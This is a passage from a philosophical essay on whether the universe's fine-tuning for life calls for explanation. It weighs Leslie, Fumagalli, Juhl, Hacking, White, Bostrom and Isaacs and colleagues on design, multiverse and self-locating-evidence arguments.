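The objection still has some force. The prisoner knows what firing squads are for, so he knows that fifty misses are very improbable and that somebody might have had a reason to arrange them. The boy and the person from the incubator learn similar facts about the people or machines responsible for them. But we know of nothing that was trying to prevent life, and nobody has told us how the universe got its constants. The stories show that a fact can be evidence even if we had to be alive to observe it, but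 they can't show that our universe resembles a rigged lottery, because we lack the background knowledge that makes rigging a plausible suspicion.

### Pebbles

Cory Juhl argued in 2006 that we should expect fine-tuning. Almost anything larger than microscopic depends for its existence on a great many independent facts, and he calls such things causally ramified. A pebble, for example, would not exist without suitable forces and particles, a planet, and a long geological history, but nobody argues from its existence to God or many universes.

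Fumagalli agrees that improbability alone does not make a fact call for explanation. He replies with a case like Baras's typing monkey, but Fumagalli's monkey types the whole first canto of Dante's *Inferno* without a mistake. The reply works only if life is more like the canto than like gibberish, which Juhl disputes. Leslie's account at least gives a reason to accept that comparison, since a multiverse with a selection effect would explain why we see a universe fit for observers but not why there is a pebble in a particular garden.

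Juhl is right that once we know life exists and is complicated, we should not be surprised that it depends on many things. But we can still wonder why life exists if those conditions were unlikely to be met.

In 2007 Juhl also objected that supporters of fine-tuning arguments use the same evidence twice. Someone who believes in God partly because living things exist has already used the fact that the universe permits life and cannot use it again to support the same belief. Fumagalli accepts that this limits the arguments, but he thinks their supporters can avoid the problem by using evidence that does not entail a life-permitting universe, such as purely logical arguments for God.

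### Can a constant be improbable?

The arithmetic for straws and sharpshooters uses probabilities that we can roughly estimate, but it is much less clear that a physical constant's value has a probability. An old objection is that there is only one universe, so there are no statistics about what universes are usually like. Leslie replies that if a demon had settled our universe's properties by throwing dice, those properties would be a matter of probability even if no other universe could ever exist. Physics could supply such probabilities without a demon. Many physicists think that a single force split into four as the early universe cooled, and quantum chance may have settled how it split.

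Parfit replies that we need to compare only universes with our laws and different initial conditions, not every conceivable universe. Physicists can then work out what proportion of these would contain stars and life, which he takes to be less than one in a billion billion. As Parfit recognizes, this proportion gives a probability only if each set of conditions was equally likely. If the conditions that allow life were much more likely than the rest, he thinks an impersonal force or fundamental law might have made them so.

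Timothy McGrew and colleagues raised a more technical objection in 2001. Suppose a constant could have had any value, however large, and we have no reason to favour one stretch of values over another. The possible values divide into infinitely many stretches of equal length, which should then all have the same probability. If that probability is zero, the total is zero, and if it is above zero, the total is infinite. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the stretches cannot all be equally probable. Mark Colyvan and colleagues pointed out that every finite range is equally narrow compared with an infinite one, so life would seem finely tuned even if a constant could vary by a factor of a billion billion without harming it.

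Fumagalli thinks that physics can often limit the range of possible values. The standard models of physics, for example, are mathematically well defined only up to the Planck scale, and the values that allow life can still be a tiny part of the range that remains. Where no limits are available, he suggests using infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction. This lets the probabilities add up, but it doesn't seem to answer the point about narrowness, because any finite range would have an infinitesimal probability, even one spanning a factor of a billion billion. Limits from physics look like the better reply, although they show only where our present theories stop working, and a constant might have been able to take values beyond them.

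Sober also finds the objection unconvincing. According to *Does probability refute evolution?*, he thinks we can choose a probability distribution in a principled way, as the limit of a family of distributions.

Scientists have a reason to look for a deeper theory even without appealing to probabilities, because they generally prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* points out that our best physical theories have about twenty free parameters, numbers that physicists have to measure because the theories do not supply them. But this reason has little to do with life, since a simple theory with one constant could be finely tuned and an untidy theory with fifty could lack fine-tuning.

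### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli sets out the case for explanation as an argument with three premises:

- The universe is fine-tuned for intelligent life.
- Fine-tuning is much more probable if something other than pure chance is responsible than if pure chance is.
- If both of those are true, we should accept that something other than pure chance is responsible.

He uses "fine-tuning" to mean the match between the universe's actual values and the very narrow range that permits life. His alternatives to chance are a designer, a multiverse, and future physical theories that would account for the constants. He does not choose among them, and he spends most of the paper defending the argument against five kinds of objection.

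He defends the first premise against the objection that we do not know what forms life could take. He says we don't need a definition of intelligent life to see that it could not develop in a universe that collapsed almost immediately or expanded too fast for stars to form.

The second premise is harder to assess because it groups together all the alternatives to pure chance. The probability of fine-tuning without pure chance depends on how much weight each alternative deserves, and not all of them predict it. A future theory might show that the constants had to have certain values without making it less surprising that those values allow life. Leslie imagines finding MADE BY GOD in the crystals of granite all over the world. He calls it "ingeniously idiotic" for a philosopher to reply that no other crystal patterns were ever really possible.

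The third premise is too strong because it leaves out prior probabilities. Baras's demon would have made the die rolls far more likely, but it was still not worth believing in. Fumagalli knows this and elsewhere asks for alternatives that are plausible at first sight. Adding that condition makes the argument much better, but also brings it close to Leslie's principle, and critics can still deny that any of the alternatives is plausible enough.

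Some critics say that every explanation has to stop somewhere and fine-tuning is as good a place as any. Fumagalli answers that an extremely improbable match is a bad place to stop while better options remain. Others object that nobody can test the alternatives. He replies that a lack of evidence counts against an alternative only if we should have expected to find some by now, and that critics have not produced clear evidence for chance either. This is a reasonable defence against someone who insists on chance, but it does not help much against someone with no view about where the constants came from.

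Fumagalli also gives more weight to life's value than Leslie does. He thinks that value further supports the claim that fine-tuning needs explaining, and helps show why people don't make similar arguments about pebbles. Intelligent beings can explore the cosmos, make moral decisions and wonder about the meaning of their existence, and he says valuing those abilities does not depend on a bias towards humans.

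But life's value makes life more probable only if something was likely to act on that value. A designer might, and so might the creative ethical principle Leslie favours, but a process that produces universes at random would not. Fumagalli replies that evidence for any one alternative to chance also supports the alternatives as a group. That is true, but the amount of support then depends on how probable design was initially. For someone who thinks a designer very improbable, life's value adds almost nothing, and the case for an explanation has to rest mainly on the multiverse.

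## Would many universes explain what we observe?

A multiverse can explain what we observe only if it would make what we observe unsurprising. With enough universes, it was almost certain that at least one would suit life. Philosophers have argued since 1987 about whether the fact we need to explain is that some universe suits life, and the answer determines how widely Leslie's principle applies.

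### Monkeys, fish and archers

Leslie thinks a multiverse explains very little on its own. In section 1.19 he imagines three men, each looking at a sonnet that a monkey has supposedly typed by chance. Mr Henry learns that a vast number of other men are visiting similar rooms, enough to make it likely that one of them would find a sonnet. This should not reassure him, because nearly all of them are looking at gibberish and he should have expected the same. Mr Richard learns that only one monkey ever had a typewriter, and that a gunman would have shot him at its first mistake. This helps him no more than it helped the survivor of the firing squad.

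Mr Thomas learns both that there were vastly many monkeys, each with its own man, and that only the men whose monkeys typed sonnets would live. He could then expect that somebody would survive and that any survivor would be looking at a sonnet. Leslie thinks we are like Mr Thomas. Many universes make it likely that one of them permits life, an observation selection effect ensures that any observers are in such a universe, and the two ideas "must work in harness".

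The other universes also have to be real. To explain his catch, the angler in the fishing story needs a lake with many actual fish. He cannot explain it by listing the lengths that a lone fish might have had.

Section 5.32 shows how the many-universes explanation fails without a selection effect. A mad tsar orders Ivan, a peasant who has never held a bow, to hit the centre of a target two hundred yards away. If he misses, he and his whole village will be killed. Ivan hits the centre. He might credit the village priest's prayers, but he could not explain his success by saying that billions of Ivans in parallel universes were also shooting, so one or two were likely to succeed. The Ivans who miss are observers too, and they see the executioners coming. Even if there are billions of Ivans, this one should have expected to miss. Lifeless universes are different because they contain nobody to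 observe that they are lifeless.

### The gambler who saw a double six

Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that some multiverse explanations rest on a fallacy. In his example, a gambler enters a room just as someone is about to roll two dice, and is invited to bet on how many rolls there have been that night. He asks to see the next roll first, and when it is a double six, he decides that there have probably been many. This is a mistake, because the chance of a double six on that roll was 1 in 36 whatever had happened earlier. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. He accused Leslie and the physicist Paul Davies of committing it when they appealed to John Wheeler's oscillating cosmos, in which one big bang follows another and the physical constants change each time.

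Oddly, Hacking accepted the same kind of explanation if every possible big-bang universe exists, because ours must then be among them. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* objects that this case differs from Wheeler's cycles only in providing certainty rather than high probability. Even that difference vanishes if the cycles never end and each has the same small chance of permitting life.

Leslie, McGrath and Whitaker all pointed out in 1988 that Hacking's story has no selection effect, since his gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was. Suppose instead that the gambler had to wait outside until somebody rolled a double six. He would have a 1 in 36 chance of being called in if the plan was to roll only once, but he would almost certainly be called in if the plan was to keep going for up to a thousand rolls. His being there is therefore evidence for the longer plan.

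Leslie notes in section 6.29 that the details of the plan matter. The roller might instead make a thousand rolls and invite the gambler in only if the thousandth is a double six. The gambler can still see only a double six, but his chance of getting in is back to 1 in 36, because the first 999 rolls could not have helped him. So a selection effect and a large number of trials can explain the observation only if the other trials could also have produced it.

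### This universe or some universe?

Roger White's objection, which he published in 2000 and which Phil Dowe had anticipated in 1998, in effect treats our universe as the thousandth roll. Suppose that one configuration in 1,000 permits life, and that each universe gets its configuration at random, independently of the others. If there is only one universe, the chance that some universe permits life is 0.1 per cent. If there are 5,000, it is

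1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent

But the chance that this universe permits life is 0.1 per cent in both cases.

If all we knew was that some universe permits life, the odds on 5,000 universes rather than one would rise by a factor of about 993. If we know that this universe permits life, White says, they should not rise at all. We know both facts, but he argues that we have to use the more specific one. Hacking gives an example of what goes wrong if we don't. John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is ravaging the Gulf of Mexico. If we knew only that he drowned in Lake Ontario or the Gulf, the hurricane might be the best explanation. But we know he drowned in Lake Ontario, so we shouldn't blame the hurricane.

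In 1989, Leslie had already accepted White's main premise, that other universes do not improve our own universe's chances. In section 1.12, he imagines firing an arrow at random into a forest and hitting Mr Brown. He calls this persuasive evidence that the forest is full of people, even though the other people did not make Mr Brown more likely to be hit. Similarly, he says, we are just as lucky to be here if there are other universes, but our luck is less amazing. He compares winning one lottery with a thousand million tickets to winning three lotteries in a row with a thousand tickets each. The two are equally improbable, but only the second is amazing, because somebody was likely to win the big lottery.

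But feeling less amazed is evidence only if some probability has changed. In Mr Brown's case, that depends on what people knew beforehand. Suppose the arrow was equally likely to land in any of 10,000 places, and each person in the forest occupies a different one. The archer doesn't know who is in the forest. His chance of hitting somebody was 1 in 10,000 if one person was there and 1 in 2 if 5,000 were, so when he learns that he hit somebody, he should suspect a crowd. Mrs Brown, however, already knew that her husband was in the forest. His chance of being hit was 1 in 10,000 whether or not anyone else was there, so she learns nothing from his injury about how many others there were. Leslie reasons about the universe like the archer, while White reasons like Mrs Brown.

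### Bostrom's symmetry argument and the messenger

Bostrom takes Leslie's side. Let M be the hypothesis that there are many universes, E the fact that our universe permits life, and E′ the fact that some universe does. White accepts that E′ supports M and denies that E does:

P(M | E′) > P(M), but P(M | E) = P(M)

It follows that once we know some universe permits life, learning that ours does must make M less probable. To balance this, learning that a different universe permits life would have to make M more probable. Bostrom thinks this can't be right, because we know nothing about our universe that would justify treating it differently from the others.

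White has a good reply to the symmetry argument if he may assume from the start that our universe exists. Only the existence of the other universes would then depend on M, so learning that one of them contains life would prove M. Mrs Brown could say the same if she heard that the arrow had hit a stranger. The symmetry argument therefore works only against someone who may not make that assumption.

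Bostrom's second argument is a parable about how we come by our evidence. You are an angel, and God has gone away to create either one universe or many, which you think equally likely. A messenger returns and tells you that a particular universe, α, exists. What you should conclude depends on what he was looking for:

- **Case 1.** He looked at any universe God had made. He was sure to find one, so his report is no evidence of others.
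- **Case 2.** He set out to discover whether α existed and searched until he found it. This is evidence of many universes, because α is more likely to be among many than to be the only one.
- **Case 3a.** He looked for a universe with observers, and God had made sure there would be at least one. Again he was sure to find one, so you learn nothing about the number.
- **Case 3b.** He looked for a universe with observers, but God had left their existence to chance and the chance was small for each universe. His report favours many universes, because a single one would probably have given him nothing to report.

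With the earlier numbers, the angel in Case 3b would go from even odds to about 993 to 1 in favour of 5,000 universes. Bostrom thinks our situation is closest to Case 3, since we can observe only universes that exist and have observers, and that it matches Case 3b if nothing guaranteed that there would be any such universe. Case 2 is a bad model because nobody chose our universe in advance and then checked whether it existed.

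The parable also limits how much support a multiverse can get. Having 50,000 universes rather than 5,000 raises the chance of at least one inhabited universe only from 99.3 per cent to almost 100 per cent. More universes make α more likely to exist, but they also make the messenger less likely to pick α from among the inhabited ones, and the two effects cancel.

According to Bostrom, E′ (that at least one universe permits life) is surprising on the chance hypothesis, and E is surprising only because it implies E′. Leslie likewise wants to explain why anyone, anywhere, observes a universe fit for life, whereas White wants to explain why this universe is fit for life.

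### Evidence about where we are

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, agree with White that we must use our specific evidence, but they doubt that he has the right probability for it. Suppose each universe has a number stamped on the outside, where its inhabitants can't see it. Universe One has a 0.1 per cent chance of permitting life. Roger lives in Universe One but doesn't know that, so he can't assume that "my universe permits life" had the same probability. His evidence is self-locating, meaning that it concerns his own place in the world. Emily Adlam uses a similar framework in *Against Self-Location* (2024), where a whole multiverse counts as a single possible world and its universes are places within it.

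Philosophers have no agreed rule for this kind of evidence, so Isaacs and colleagues try three. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, you judge each hypothesis by how likely it makes it that at least one observer has exactly your evidence. Under self-indication, you judge it by how many such observers you would expect if it were true. Under self-sampling, you judge it by the proportion of all observers you would expect to have your evidence, counting the proportion as zero if there are no observers.

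In their simplest model, each inhabited universe is a room with one observer, the room has one of four colours, and yours is black. With 5,000 universes instead of their four, their formulas multiply the odds on many universes by these amounts:

| Rule | If every universe has life | If one in 1,000 has life |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 4 | about 2,850 |
| Self-indication | 5,000 | 5,000 |
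| Self-sampling | 1 | about 993 |

Under all three rules, our being alive in a fine-tuned universe is evidence for a multiverse. But under self-indication, the rarity of life makes no difference, so the argument does not depend on fine-tuning. White made this point in 2003, but he was wrong to think that rarer life would also weaken the self-indication argument. Rarer life reduces the expected number of observers in the same proportion on both hypotheses.

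None of the rules is easy to accept. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, reading almost any 410-page book could raise the probability of a multiverse of 10^100 universes from one in a million to nearly one, because those exact words are much more likely to appear somewhere among that many universes. Self-indication favours hypotheses with large populations whatever we observe. Self-sampling avoids these results but leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose a device has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity in 2200, and that otherwise we will spread across the universe for a billion years. Under self-sampling, we should be almost certain that the device will work, because if humanity survived, people living this early would be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lived.

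Isaacs and colleagues therefore prove two theorems that cover many other rules. They assume that each universe's character is independent of the others', that our evidence depends only on what is inside our own universe, and that differences that don't affect anybody's evidence don't affect how well a hypothesis is supported. Under the first theorem, if each universe has a chance p of containing life, our evidence supports n universes over one whenever n is less than 1/p. In the running example, our evidence therefore supports any multiverse of up to 999 universes over a single universe.

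If each universe has a probability p of 0.1 per cent of being inhabited, the chance that exactly one of two universes is inhabited is 2p(1 − p), or 0.1998 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if there is only one universe. We can't tell from inside an inhabited universe whether there is an empty one as well, so our evidence can't cancel the two-universe hypothesis's advantage of nearly two to one.

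Applying the argument to a multiverse of 5,000 universes requires the second theorem, which adds the assumption that if every universe had life, our evidence would not count against there being many universes. This assumption is less secure, as the paper acknowledges. Someone who uses self-sampling could reject it by arguing that our universe looks surprisingly empty for an inhabited one.

*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, an undated reply to Isaacs and colleagues, defends White. It argues that we should treat the existence of this universe as background knowledge when we reason from fine-tuning, because otherwise the support for many universes might come from this universe's mere existence. In its main example, two fair coins decide whether each of two rooms exists. Any room that exists contains a sleeper, who wakes only if two dice land on a double six. Jane wakes up without knowing which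 sleeper she is. The initial probability of two rooms was 1/4. Given that this room exists, it is 1/2, because the other coin is still fair. It stays at 1/2 when we add that she is awake in this room, so the dice seem to be irrelevant.

This shows that White's position is coherent, but not that the dice are irrelevant to what Jane should finally believe. The paper also calculates the probability of two rooms when she takes account of being one particular observer among all those there might have been. On self-sampling, that probability is 71/143, or just under 1/2, whereas it would be 1/3 if sleepers always woke. So if Jane uses self-sampling and learns that waking required a double six, she should become more confident that there are two rooms. The paper describes fine-tuning as merely weakening some evidence against a second room, but the final probability is the same under either description.

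Until she woke up in her room, Jane also had no way of knowing that it existed. We are in the same position with our universe, which makes us more like the archer than like Mrs Brown. Leslie and Bostrom therefore seem to have the stronger argument, although if they accept self-indication, they would have to stop attributing the result to fine-tuning.

If White is right after all, a multiverse is not a tidy explanation of the fact that this universe permits life, and it gives us no reason to say that this fact calls for explanation. Design might still give us a reason. If a designer made half of all universes fit for life, this universe's chance of permitting life would rise from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent. But White's objection would also apply to design if the designer just made so many random universes that one was bound to permit life, as the well-wisher stocks the lake with fish of every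 length.

Leslie partly anticipated this in section 5.33. A man who survives a firing squad might attribute his survival to the squad's friendliness, even if he is convinced that there were enough squads for a few people to survive by luck, because friendliness would have made his own survival much more likely. Leslie concedes that theists could say the same about universes, though he suspects that this is not a particularly good reason to prefer their explanation. His suspicion is defensible if the fact to explain is that observers exist somewhere, since a large enough multiverse makes that almost certain without God. If the fact is that this universe permits life, the likelihoods favour design, and an opponent has to argue that design has a very low prior probability.
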